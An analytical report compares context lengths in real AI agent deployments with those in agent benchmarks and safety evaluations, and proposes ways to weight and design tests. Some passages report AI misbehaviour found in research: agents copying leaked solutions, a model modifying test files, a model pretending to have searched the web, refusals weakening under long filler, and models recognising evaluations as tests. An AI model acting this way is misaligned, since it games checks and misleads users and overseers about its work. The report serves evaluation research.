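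Missing text in the public datasets makes it harder to explain context lengths than to measure them. The datasets that include text come mostly from public software projects, so text is most often missing for company work.

The models in the traces are also out of date. In TraceLab, Claude Opus 4.7 made up 63% of Claude Code use, and GPT-5.5 made up nearly half of Codex use. TraceLab ends in June 2026, so it cannot include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2. *AgentLogs* continues until late September, but its most common model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 25.9% of turns, and another 25.3% of turns have no model recorded.

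In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a full year of unsampled production traffic from Chutes, a company that runs models for customers. The data cover both popular and rarely used models, and the longer record helps to show what changes when people switch models. However, the data cover language model use in general, so they do not replace data on agents.

Limited geographic coverage is probably the least serious gap in the public data on context length. Median context was nearly the same for Copilot's users in the United States and those of Ant Group, a Chinese company. The products differ too much for a proper comparison, but the similarity gives no reason to expect a large difference between countries. Daily patterns of use and the number of tokens needed for the same text in another language are more likely to vary.

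### Why companies withhold data

An agent's context can contain anything the agent has read, including source code, emails, client documents and passwords. Companies that remove all of this still have reasons to withhold the rest. Arya and colleagues cite the confidentiality of clients and operations. Wang and colleagues collected as much data about each call at Alibaba as the company's privacy policy allowed, so they stored the content only in hashed form.

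Token counts can also be commercially sensitive. Someone who knew how many tokens each model processed could use public prices to estimate a company's revenue, or server data to estimate its costs. Ant Group does not disclose its total workload or the exact size of its cluster. Liu and colleagues replace the names of Copilot's models with letters, and warn that data from the servers could reveal how the company runs them.

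### Ways to share more

The easiest remedy is for providers to publish percentiles. Microsoft could add the 90th and 99th percentiles of Copilot's context length, since Liu and colleagues have already plotted the full distribution. IBM's figures come from counting calls in 20 ranges between one token and one million, with no text or session identifiers.

IBM's ranges are so wide that the median could be anywhere between 50K and 100K, and without session identifiers no one can work out each session's peak. Narrower ranges and a second set of counts for session peaks would solve both problems without revealing any text.

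A trace generator provides more detail by producing artificial sessions that resemble real ones. Microsoft plans to release one called AgenticTraceSim for Deep Research. Arya and colleagues fitted it to six features of the real data: when sessions start, how many calls they have, how contexts grow, which type of model comes next, how much comes from the cache and how long the pauses last. It also preserves relationships between these features. For example, sessions with more calls tend to reach longer contexts.

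Arya and colleagues also tried a generator that matched each feature separately, without preserving the relationships between features. It failed to reproduce the benefit of a memory-saving method that they had tested on the real data. We can see how well the full generator matches the peak contexts by converting their memory estimates to tokens.

| Peak context | Real sessions | Artificial sessions |
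|---|---|---|
| Median | 84K | 71K |
| 90th percentile | 194K | 183K |
| 99th percentile | 267K | 270K |

The median in the artificial data is 16% too low, but the longest contexts closely match the real ones. Individual call lengths match less well because Arya and colleagues tuned the generator to the peak lengths. Designers who need realistic lengths at every call should use the data with caution.

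A generator also reproduces only the behaviour its developers modelled. If real agents sometimes repeat the same failed search for an hour and the developers left this out, the artificial sessions will not contain it. We can also learn little about a customer-service agent from a generator fitted to Deep Research.

Hashed traces avoid this problem because they preserve the order and length of calls and show which parts repeat. They work well for measuring context length but have limits in tests of servers, as *AgentReplay* (2026) explains. Suppose a model wrote a 200-token reply in the original session, and the reply became part of the next context. In a test based on lengths alone, the server's model writes a different 200-token reply. The next call then contains text that does not match what the server just stored, so the server may have to process those 200 tokens again, which would make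 it look slower than it would be in real use.

A common logging standard would address the cause of the disagreements among the figures. Copilot can already export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. According to Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, the export includes token use, tool calls, models and session duration. It also includes prompts and responses, which companies would have to remove before sharing their records.

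Figures in a shared file format still can't be compared if they measure different things. Even within Microsoft 365, the coding agent counts cached tokens differently from the other three applications. Arya and colleagues therefore call for definitions of cache reuse that do not depend on the provider.

Chen and colleagues propose that every system pass on an identifier for the application, an identifier for the session, and a signal when the session ends. The purpose is to help servers decide what to keep in memory, but analysts could also use this information to group calls correctly and distinguish finished sessions from idle ones. To follow subagents, analysts would also need an identifier for each context and a record of which context started it.

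The technical work required seems small. Fu and colleagues built a system in which the agent program reports when it adds, replaces or removes messages or starts a separate context. Connecting each of six agent programs to it took 26 to 216 lines of code. Getting competing providers to agree on definitions and publish the results is likely to be harder.

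## How the length of tests compares with the length of use

Researchers keep a full record of every test run, so test lengths are easier to determine than the length of ordinary use. Agent benchmarks are longer than a typical session but shorter than the sessions in which agents do much of their work. Most safety evaluations are far shorter than even a typical session.

### Agent benchmarks

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, each with and without reasoning. In most combinations of benchmark, model and reasoning setting, tasks averaged between 12 and 62 model calls. The number of calls varied much more when Gemma ran without reasoning on ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, where the average was 109 and one task took 786.

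Contexts grew longest on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems from GitHub. They reached 69K–80K tokens on average, depending on the model, and never exceeded 166K. With Qwen, the averages were about 64K on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 53K on GAIA, which tests general assistants.

These figures measure the context built up by the end of a task, so most calls had less. If a context grows steadily from 20K to 75K tokens, the average call has just under 48K. By comparison, the median call in Copilot has 68K, and Claude Code calls in *TraceLab* read a median of 126K from the cache alone.

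The older SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each problem four times. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Across a model's runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically twice the lowest, and up to 30 times as high.

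These token counts are cumulative across calls, so they don't imply long contexts. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 31 tool uses per problem on this benchmark and Qwen3-Coder about 50. Fifty calls with 30K tokens each add up to 1.5 million tokens.

*TokenCast* (2026) gives medians for newer models in two agent programs. GPT-5.4 used 245K tokens over 21 calls in one and 315K over 20 calls in the other. Dividing tokens by calls gives an average context of 12K–24K tokens across the five larger models. A limit on the runs may have kept these figures low. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 42% and 54% of the problems, about the same as the 51% it solved in another study on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

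### One task or a whole project

Zhu and colleagues object that a benchmark task resembles a single turn from a longer project. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to implement an adaptive-rejection sampler, a statistical tool. A developer would normally ask for this in the middle of other work, when the context already held everything the agent had read and written that day, but in the benchmark the agent starts with an empty history.

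In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents solve up to 40 SWE-bench Pro problems from the same project in one session. No single problem came near 200K tokens when the agent solved it in a separate session, but the history of a whole shared session grew to about 900K.

The objection applies less to the typical session. The median *TraceLab* session has one user message and 15 calls triggered by tools, so a benchmark run with 20 to 60 calls is longer. But the average session has 9.2 turns, and one in a hundred has 137 or more. These long sessions make up a much larger share of calls than of sessions, and a single-task benchmark doesn't reproduce their contexts.

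A few newer benchmarks continue one session across several requests. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 coding tasks with 5 to 15 rounds of requests each, and the agent keeps its history and files from one round to the next. The tasks average 8.7 rounds, close to the average number of turns in *TraceLab*.

### Long-document tests

Long-document tests can be much longer than most contexts in use, but they usually consist of a single question about a large text. Chatterjee (2026), in *PACE*, points out that an agent's context instead arrives over many turns, and that the agent may need a definition long after it appeared, with unrelated work in between.

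A common example is MRCR v2, in which a model must find the right one among several similar passages hidden in a long text. Scores at one million tokens have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Research & Development World gives 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. Froger and colleagues cite a DeepSeek paper that gives Opus 4.6 a score of 92.9. The test settings evidently vary, which makes scores from different sources hard to compare.

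A good score on a long-context test does not guarantee good work in a long session. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, either on isolated tasks or on tasks within long sessions. Both kinds of training raised its scores on the long-context test MRCR, and the confidence intervals for the two overlapped, but only training within long sessions improved its coding in long sessions.

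### Safety evaluations

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares collections of agent transcripts that researchers use to test whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour. In three earlier collections, the average transcript has five or six turns and between 470 and 780 tokens. ATBench's own transcripts average nine turns and 3,950 tokens, less than half the length of Copilot's standing instructions, and a monitor for real coding sessions would have to read far more. Even on these short transcripts, GPT-5.4 classified only 73.7% correctly, when guessing would give about 50%.

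Tests of the agents' own behaviour are also short. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) had simulated attackers try to talk agents into unsafe actions, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. LongSafety, a test designed for long inputs, averages 5,424 words per input according to *TRACE* (2026), which is roughly 7K tokens.

| Test | Kind | Length | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
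| SWE-bench Verified, from *TokenCast* | Agent benchmark | 12K–24K tokens | Average context per call, estimated from medians |
| SWE-bench Pro, from Yuan and colleagues | Agent benchmark | 69K–80K tokens | Mean context built up over a task |
| *EvoCode-Bench* | Agent benchmark | 5–15 rounds | Range per task |
| MRCR v2 | Long document | Up to 1M tokens | Length chosen by the tester |
| R-Judge, from Li and colleagues | Safety | 5.3 turns, 470 tokens | Mean transcript |
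| *ATBench* | Safety | 9.0 turns, 3,950 tokens | Mean transcript |
| LongSafety, from *TRACE* | Safety | About 7K tokens | Mean input, converted from words |
| *BLINDSPOT* | Safety | 14.7 turns | Mean conversation |

The papers define a turn differently, so their turn counts are only roughly comparable. The gap in tokens is large enough that these differences don't matter. The median Copilot call has 17 times as many tokens as the average ATBench transcript and about 145 times as many as the average R-Judge transcript.

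### The same tasks in a longer session

Short tests are not enough if agents behave differently in longer sessions. The best evidence that they do comes from Froger and colleagues, who gave agents the same tasks with the same grading, once in separate sessions and once in a single long one. In the long session, the agent kept its conversation and saved files, but the project's code was reset to the correct starting point before each problem.

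The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Pro problems solved. With the 200K window, the program compacted the history whenever it neared the limit, typically seven times per session with GPT-5.4. With the 1M window, nearly all the history stayed in the context.

| Model | Separate sessions | One session, 200K window | One session, 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
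| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 45.8 | 25.6 | – |
| Muse Glimmer-30B, trained in long sessions | 48.0 | 42.0 | – |

At 200K, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost less than the margin of error. They also scored close to their usual level on GAIA2, a test in which the agent manages email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost about six points on both benchmarks. The three models are within four points of each other in separate sessions but 14 points apart in a session with the 1M window, so a short test would miss most of the difference.

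The improvement in Muse Glimmer-30B suggests that developers could avoid much of the loss at longer lengths by training models differently. Most of the improvement came from training with about 100K tokens of earlier history in the context. Training on the same tasks without that history left the gap at 21.9 points.

GPT-5.4 was also less consistent in the long sessions, although its average score barely changed. It solved 44.5% of the SWE-bench Pro problems in all three attempts when it worked on each problem separately, but only 36.9% in the long sessions.

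All three larger models wrote 20–60% fewer output tokens in long sessions. On GAIA2, the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. Some of this reduction was sensible, since an agent that has already explored a project doesn't need to do it again. But agents also reused scripts with hidden mistakes. One script stopped after fetching 130 contacts, even when there were more. Runs with scripts that stopped at a fixed number succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked whether they had everything. The two groups may also have had different tasks, so the scripts may not explain the whole difference.

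These experiments measure the effect of history as a whole. Familiarity with the project probably helped the agents, so length alone could be more harmful than the scores indicate.

Older models seem to lose more performance as contexts get longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks came after a longer history. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks such as repeating words. Chroma sells a database for retrieving small pieces of text, so it benefits if people believe that long contexts work badly.

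### When more context helps

In *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored four to six points higher with a 1M window than with a 200K one, even though it could also keep notes in files. This seems to contradict Froger and colleagues. The results may differ because the *EdgeBench* agent worked on one task for 12 hours, so its early attempts remained relevant, while most of the history in the long SWE-bench Pro sessions concerned problems that the agent had already finished. The models also differ, and Opus 4.8 may be better at using a long context than Opus 4.6.

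Removing history can also cause failures. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents did worse as the researchers gave them less room for history, even though they could look up the lost information again. On GAIA2, Froger and colleagues found that a 32K context window reduced the success of all three models in separate sessions. With that limit, Opus 4.6 did 5.6 points better on search tasks in one long session than in separate ones, perhaps because its saved scripts made up for the small window.

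*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which blames the number of steps rather than context length, used simple artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, and presented each in three ways:

- With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64.
- With a shortened history, the factor was 0.50, so success fell faster.
- With all the steps in a single message, the factor was 0.67, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first.

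Shortening the history also removes information, so the second result does not show that length is harmless. The study used tasks of at most 32 steps and older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so it is weak evidence about how current models perform with 100K tokens of history.

The study's projection of 24% success on 100-step tasks is also questionable. The study reports an average reliability of 61% per step, which under its own formula would mean 2% success after eight steps and almost none after 100. The projection makes sense only if it averages over tasks with very different reliability, in which case it predicts little about any one task.

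### Recalling earlier instructions

Chatterjee tested whether a model, Qwen3-8B, still follows rules from early in a session. Each coding session began with some definitions and a rule for calculating fees. The model then answered easy questions about unrelated code until the session reached 100K tokens. Finally, it had to write code that was correct only if it applied the rule.

To save memory, the system kept only about 2,000 tokens of the session available to the model, chosen to include over 99% of what it needed. Accuracy still fell from 93% to 64% as the distance between a definition and its use grew from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens. When Chatterjee renumbered the stored tokens so that the model processed the definitions as if they were nearby, accuracy stayed at 97–100% at every distance.

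The task was equally difficult throughout, so distance itself must have caused the failures. But the model was small and worked with only 2% of its session, and each data point comes from only five sessions with three questions each. A large model with its full history may not have this problem.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) added up to 200K tokens of filler to AgentHarm, a test with harmful tasks that an agent should refuse and harmless versions that it should complete. The filler was mostly random tokens, placed after the task.

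GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without filler and 40% with 200K tokens of filler. Its score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40% according to the text. But its score on harmless tasks was zero by then, and an agent that can't complete harmless tasks is unlikely to complete harmful ones. GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length.

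The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because a real session contains coherent text and the newest request comes at the end. GPT-4.1-nano did better with coherent filler than with random tokens, and both it and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the filler came before the task.

Longer conversations can also produce more unsafe behavior. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The largest increase was in a category called long-horizon instability, where the share of unsafe conversations rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The attacker's extra attempts could explain this whole increase, even if the agent was no more likely to fail in later turns. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a rate of 62.9% after four turns would become about 92% after ten.

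Some unsafe behaviour may appear only when tasks share a session. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a setup mistake left the correct solutions in the project's hidden history. Agents found them during the first tasks and were copying them by the third, which gave the agents a perfect score. The copying never happened in separate sessions, because each agent started without knowing what earlier ones had found. In the main experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro changed existing test files 542 times in long sessions and 56 times in separate ones.

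### Length or difficulty?

Without paired tests like these, it is hard to tell whether a long context caused a failure or only accompanied a hard task. An agent that is already failing also keeps adding to its history. The 786-call run on ADE-Bench came from a model that got stuck trying to edit files. It made 2,757 edit attempts across the benchmark, and 95.4% of them failed.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where problems that used more tokens had lower success rates. But when they compared four runs of the same model on the same problem, success rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. Much of the relationship between length and failure therefore seems to come from differences between problems. The longer runs also contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so some of their length came from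 unproductive work.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tried to separate the two causes by testing nine models on tasks that require a chain of dependent repairs to a program. Success kept falling as the chains got longer, even after the contexts had nearly stopped growing. Among attempts at the same task, those with longer contexts had slightly better results (a correlation of 0.11). This doesn't prove that the extra context helped, since better models may also read more files.

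Human experts' difficulty ratings are an unreliable guide to how many tokens an agent will use on a task. Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.32) between the two. On about 7% of the problems rated as taking a developer less than 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

Paired tests keep the task the same, but the longer context always contains something the shorter one lacks. Text from earlier tasks contains useful knowledge as well as mistakes, and random filler is unlike anything an agent would normally read. Hadeliya and colleagues' results therefore do not show how a current model would respond to a harmful request after 100K tokens of its own ordinary work.

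## Designing a test that matches deployment

A test can predict an agent's success rate in deployment even if most of the test cases are shorter than real tasks, as long as the designer knows how common each length is in deployment and tests enough cases at every length.

### Weighting results by length

The designer starts by dividing use into length bands. If *w* is a band's share of use and *s* is the agent's success rate in that band, the success rate to expect in use is the sum over all *k* bands:

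*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the short band, 80% in the medium band and 60% in the long band. In use, the mix is 30% short, 45% medium and 25% long, but in the test it is 80%, 15% and 5%. The test result is 87% (72 + 12 + 3), while the success rate in use would be 78% (27 + 36 + 15). The success rate within each band is the same in both cases, so the designer can correct the figure by reweighting the bands to match use, without rerunning the test.

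The formula also works for other kinds of mismatch. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of this form that weights each type of task, such as fixing code or creating files, by how common it is among OpenClaw sessions.

A "share of use" can be a share of sessions, calls or tokens. The table shows one hypothetical set of sessions counted in all three ways, with the same success rates as before.

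| | Short | Medium | Long | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per session | 3 | 24 | 40 | |
| Average context per call | 20K | 40K | 144K | |
| Share of sessions | 80% | 15% | 5% | 87% |
| Share of calls | 30% | 45% | 25% | 78% |
| Share of tokens | 10% | 30% | 60% | 69% |

The two splits in the example could therefore describe the same users. Their sessions succeed 87% of the time, but the successful sessions use only 69% of the tokens. A user deciding whether to hand over a task needs the 87% figure, and a company that pays by the token may care more about the 69%. In real data from GitHub Copilot, weighting by tokens instead of by sessions would give sessions with a compaction almost six times as much weight.

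For questions about single actions, such as how often an agent runs a dangerous command, the designer should group calls by the context length at each call rather than the length of the whole session, because a long session also contains many calls made while its context was still short.

### Testing rare lengths

Drawing cases at random from real use gives the right mix of lengths, but it takes many cases to test rare lengths well. If 1% of use is very long, 500 random cases will include about five very long ones. Even if the agent succeeded on all five, its true failure rate at that length could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

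It is better to test 100 very long cases and give their success rate a weight of 0.01, their share of cases in use. If the agent succeeds on 40% of very long cases and 80% of all others, its success rate in use is 79.6%. The weight is essential because a plain average of the 500 random cases and the 100 extra ones would give about 73%.

The extra cases are meant to show what happens at that length. They hardly improve the overall figure, because a band with a weight of 0.01 can't change it by more than one percentage point. Lv and colleagues chose tasks in a similar way, setting a minimum number for rare types and including common types in proportion to their use.

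The 100 cases should also be 100 different tasks. In the four large collections of coding-agent runs that *Continue or Restart?* (2026) covers, repeated runs of the same task tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.8, running 10 tasks 10 times each is about as informative as running 12 different tasks once. Test cases made by cutting one long session at ten different points are probably correlated too.

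### Risk over many calls

A small risk per call adds up over a long session. If each call has an independent chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Copilot, the median session has roughly 15 calls and the 90th percentile is roughly 100. With *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1.5% over 15 calls and about 9.5% over 100. A test that used only 15-call sessions would miss most of the risk in a 100-call session, even if the risk per call never rose.

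However, calls in the same session are often not independent. Some sessions may be much riskier than others. If the chance of failure is 1% per call in a tenth of sessions and zero in the rest, the average is still 0.1% per call, but only 6.3% of 100-call sessions fail, because the failures are concentrated in the same sessions.

Mistakes can also carry over from one call to the next, as when the agents in Froger and colleagues' study reused faulty scripts. If the chance of failure per call rises from 0.1% to 0.3% halfway through a 100-call session, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. Designers should therefore run some sessions at full length and count how many fail, instead of extrapolating from short ones.

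### Where long contexts can come from

| Method | Control over length | Contents | Can it measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Exact | Irrelevant text | Yes |
| Synthetic history | Close | Invented work | Yes |
| Trace replay without text | As recorded | Stand-in text with real lengths and pauses | No, only server performance |
| Continuing a real session | As recorded | Real work | Yes, with working copies of its files and tools |

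Padding is the easiest method and the least realistic, since the agent can ignore it. Synthetic histories are closer to real work. *LOCA-bench* (2026) lengthens the context by expanding the description of the agent's environment. *AgentLongBench* (2026) generates whole histories of an agent interacting with an environment, with answers that a program can check. Accuracy dropped sharply as the histories got longer. Models also did worse at the same length when the answer lay in dense tool output, so a synthetic history should match deployment in the kind of text it contains as well as in length.

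The test's context should also grow unevenly. In *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* (2026), Georgia Tech's Systems for AI Lab recorded an OpenClaw session in which three user messages led to 130 model calls. Most calls added only a little new text, but the largest addition was around 20,000 tokens. The lab advises against adding the same amount each time. Similarly, the AI company Applied Compute found that replaying one average session repeatedly in server tests makes a server look better than it would on the full range of real sessions.

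How the calls are connected also matters. Georgia Tech's lab compared simple chains of calls with sessions that branch into subagents, keeping the total amount of new text and the rate of session arrivals the same. The 99th percentile of the wait for a first response was more than twice as long with branching, but each branching session had three times as many calls, so the server had far more work. At equal numbers of calls per second, the server could handle 21% more branching calls, because more of their text came from the cache.

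A replayed trace grows and branches realistically because it comes from a real session. But NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* explains that during replay the model makes no new decisions and the tools do not run. AgentX has the same limitation, so neither can show whether an agent does good work.

AgentX shows how much a length limit can change a test. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, removing calls above 256K tokens lowers the median context from 142,016 to 88,768 tokens. The lower figure matches the 88K median that Quilici and colleagues reported for DeepSeek V4, so the 256K limit probably explains their result better than the one-hour length of the replays does.

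### Continuing a real session

The most realistic method is to take a real session up to some point and let a new model continue. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) replays the recorded steps exactly, then hands over to the model just before a decisive step. It also replays the decisive step itself to confirm that this produces the same code change as in the original. The model gets only three steps to finish, so the test measures performance at a critical moment rather than over a whole session. Replaying the earlier steps can also be slow, and in one measurement it took 48% of the running time.

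The files and programs have to match the agent's history, or the history will include edits to a file that no longer exists. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reconstructs them from the trace and reruns the recorded tool calls. A model then scores how closely the new results match the recorded ones, and low scores show what still needs repair.

Users' later messages are harder to reuse. "No, use the other library" makes no sense if the new agent has already chosen the right one. *SWE-Together* (2026) and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) therefore use a model to play the user, based on what the real user wanted in the recorded session. This keeps the conversation coherent, but the result also depends on how well the model plays the user.

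Three details of real sessions are easy to lose:

- **Compaction.** The agent's own program should compact the history at its usual threshold during the test. If the test starts from a recorded summary, it shows only how the agent copes with a summary that another model wrote.
- **Pauses.** NVIDIA's replay software can keep the recorded pauses, shorten them or remove them. Without pauses the cache rarely expires, so the server looks faster and cheaper than it would in use. A test of the agent's work can usually skip them, unless something changes in the meantime, such as a colleague editing the same file.
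- **Tool errors.** A clean test environment may never produce the lost connections and failed services that occurred in the original session. The designer can put them back at the same points.

### Tests built from real traffic

The most thorough published test of this kind seems to be OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues chose user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

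The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

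Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model. This is encouraging for tests that continue recorded sessions with a new model. But the older model writes much more of the history in a long agent session than in a conversation, so differences between the two models could matter more.

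Realistic tests are also harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

These results do not cover long agent sessions, because the researchers left out Codex. They ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. A model imitated the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. The original session helped the model reproduce tool failures, which Williams and colleagues say often lead to misbehaviour.

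Another model then had to tell real endings from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this extra information in the simulation, the rate was only 11.6%. Misbehaviour rates in the simulation were also similar to the real ones when the same model wrote both.

### Real tasks with short contexts

Several coding benchmarks also start from real sessions, but they tend to leave out the long contexts. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) turned developers' requests at Meta into a benchmark on which five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of tasks. It used only conversations with a single user message, which made it easier to link each request to one code change but excluded every session with several user turns.

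Lv and colleagues drew 281 tasks from 76,155 OpenClaw sessions by employees of one organisation. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks. The sessions behind the tasks have nearly the same distribution of user turns and tool calls as the full set. However, the researchers rewrote each request as a standalone instruction, so the agent starts without the earlier conversation and doesn't work in the same context as the original agent.

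Epoch AI, a research group, says CursorBench also uses tasks from real sessions, in this case with the coding tool Cursor. The tasks are deliberately ambiguous and involve several files.

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, took the opposite approach and made an existing benchmark more like real use. In 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools, about half had a single user message and the 90th percentile was eight. The researchers split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into up to three messages each, which roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on success. Matching the number of messages would therefore help a lot in estimating cost, but might help little in estimating success rates.

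Splitting a task does not give the agent a long history of other work. To supply that history, researchers could cut the sessions in *SWE-chat* and *AgentLogs* at chosen context lengths and have new models continue them. As far as public sources show, nobody has done this for each length band.

### Objections to matching

The way people use AI systems changes quickly, so a test can be out of date by the time it is ready. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models, and they suggest using the most recent conversations for testing. At Meta, some of the programs needed to run old tasks expire within 30 days to a year, so Jha and colleagues have to rebuild their benchmark regularly.

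Weighting by band reduces this problem. If the split in the first example changes from 30/45/25 to 20/40/40, the designer can calculate that the expected success rate falls from 78% to 74% without running a new test. The designer needs new cases when people start using lengths the test does not include, for example after a product gets a larger context window.

A more serious objection is that people avoid lengths at which models fail. If an agent becomes unreliable at 500K tokens, experienced users will start a new session before then. Very long sessions will be rare and get a small weight, so the agent's poor performance on them will barely lower its overall score. People might use a better model at much greater lengths than the old data suggest. Designers should therefore publish the success rate for each length band and include lengths somewhat beyond current use.

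Matching deployment is also a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations in which a model is likely to misbehave and correcting for this afterwards, much as the weight of 0.01 did above. But old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new ability. Stress tests are better at finding such failures, but they don't show how often those failures will happen.

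Two contexts of equal length can have very different contents, and *AgentLongBench* shows that this affects results. A 100K context of test output may be harder or easier than one of conversation. Within each band, the designer can match the most important features, such as the type of task and the share of tool output. Matching every feature would require so many categories that most would have no cases. For this reason, Slinko and colleagues argue that no benchmark is realistic for everyone and that designers should state which use theirs represents.

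### A robot that works all day

The context length of a robot's controller hardly changes, so nearly the whole shift would fall into one length band. The designer can instead use the same formula with hours of operation. Suppose a robot succeeds at 98% of its tasks in the first hour of an eight-hour shift and 94% afterwards, perhaps because its camera gets dirty or its joints drift out of alignment. A one-hour test gives 98%, but the average over the shift is 94.5%.

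Exposure matters even more for robots than for software agents. At the rate of Figure's livestream, an eight-hour shift includes about 10,000 packages. A test of 500 packages could finish without a failure even if the failure rate were 0.6%, or about 60 failures per shift. Packages or hours are better units of exposure than controller calls, because consecutive calls receive almost the same image.

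Running every test for eight hours would be expensive. The designer could instead record situations from late in real shifts, such as a dropped package or a half-empty shelf, and start many short tests from them. A few full-shift tests would still be necessary to catch problems that build up slowly, like overheating.

If the robot also has a planner, the test needs separate length bands for it. Live video would fill the context window of Google's planner within nine minutes, and the planner would then have to drop or summarise something. About 98% of an eight-hour shift would come after that point, but a five-minute test would never reach it.
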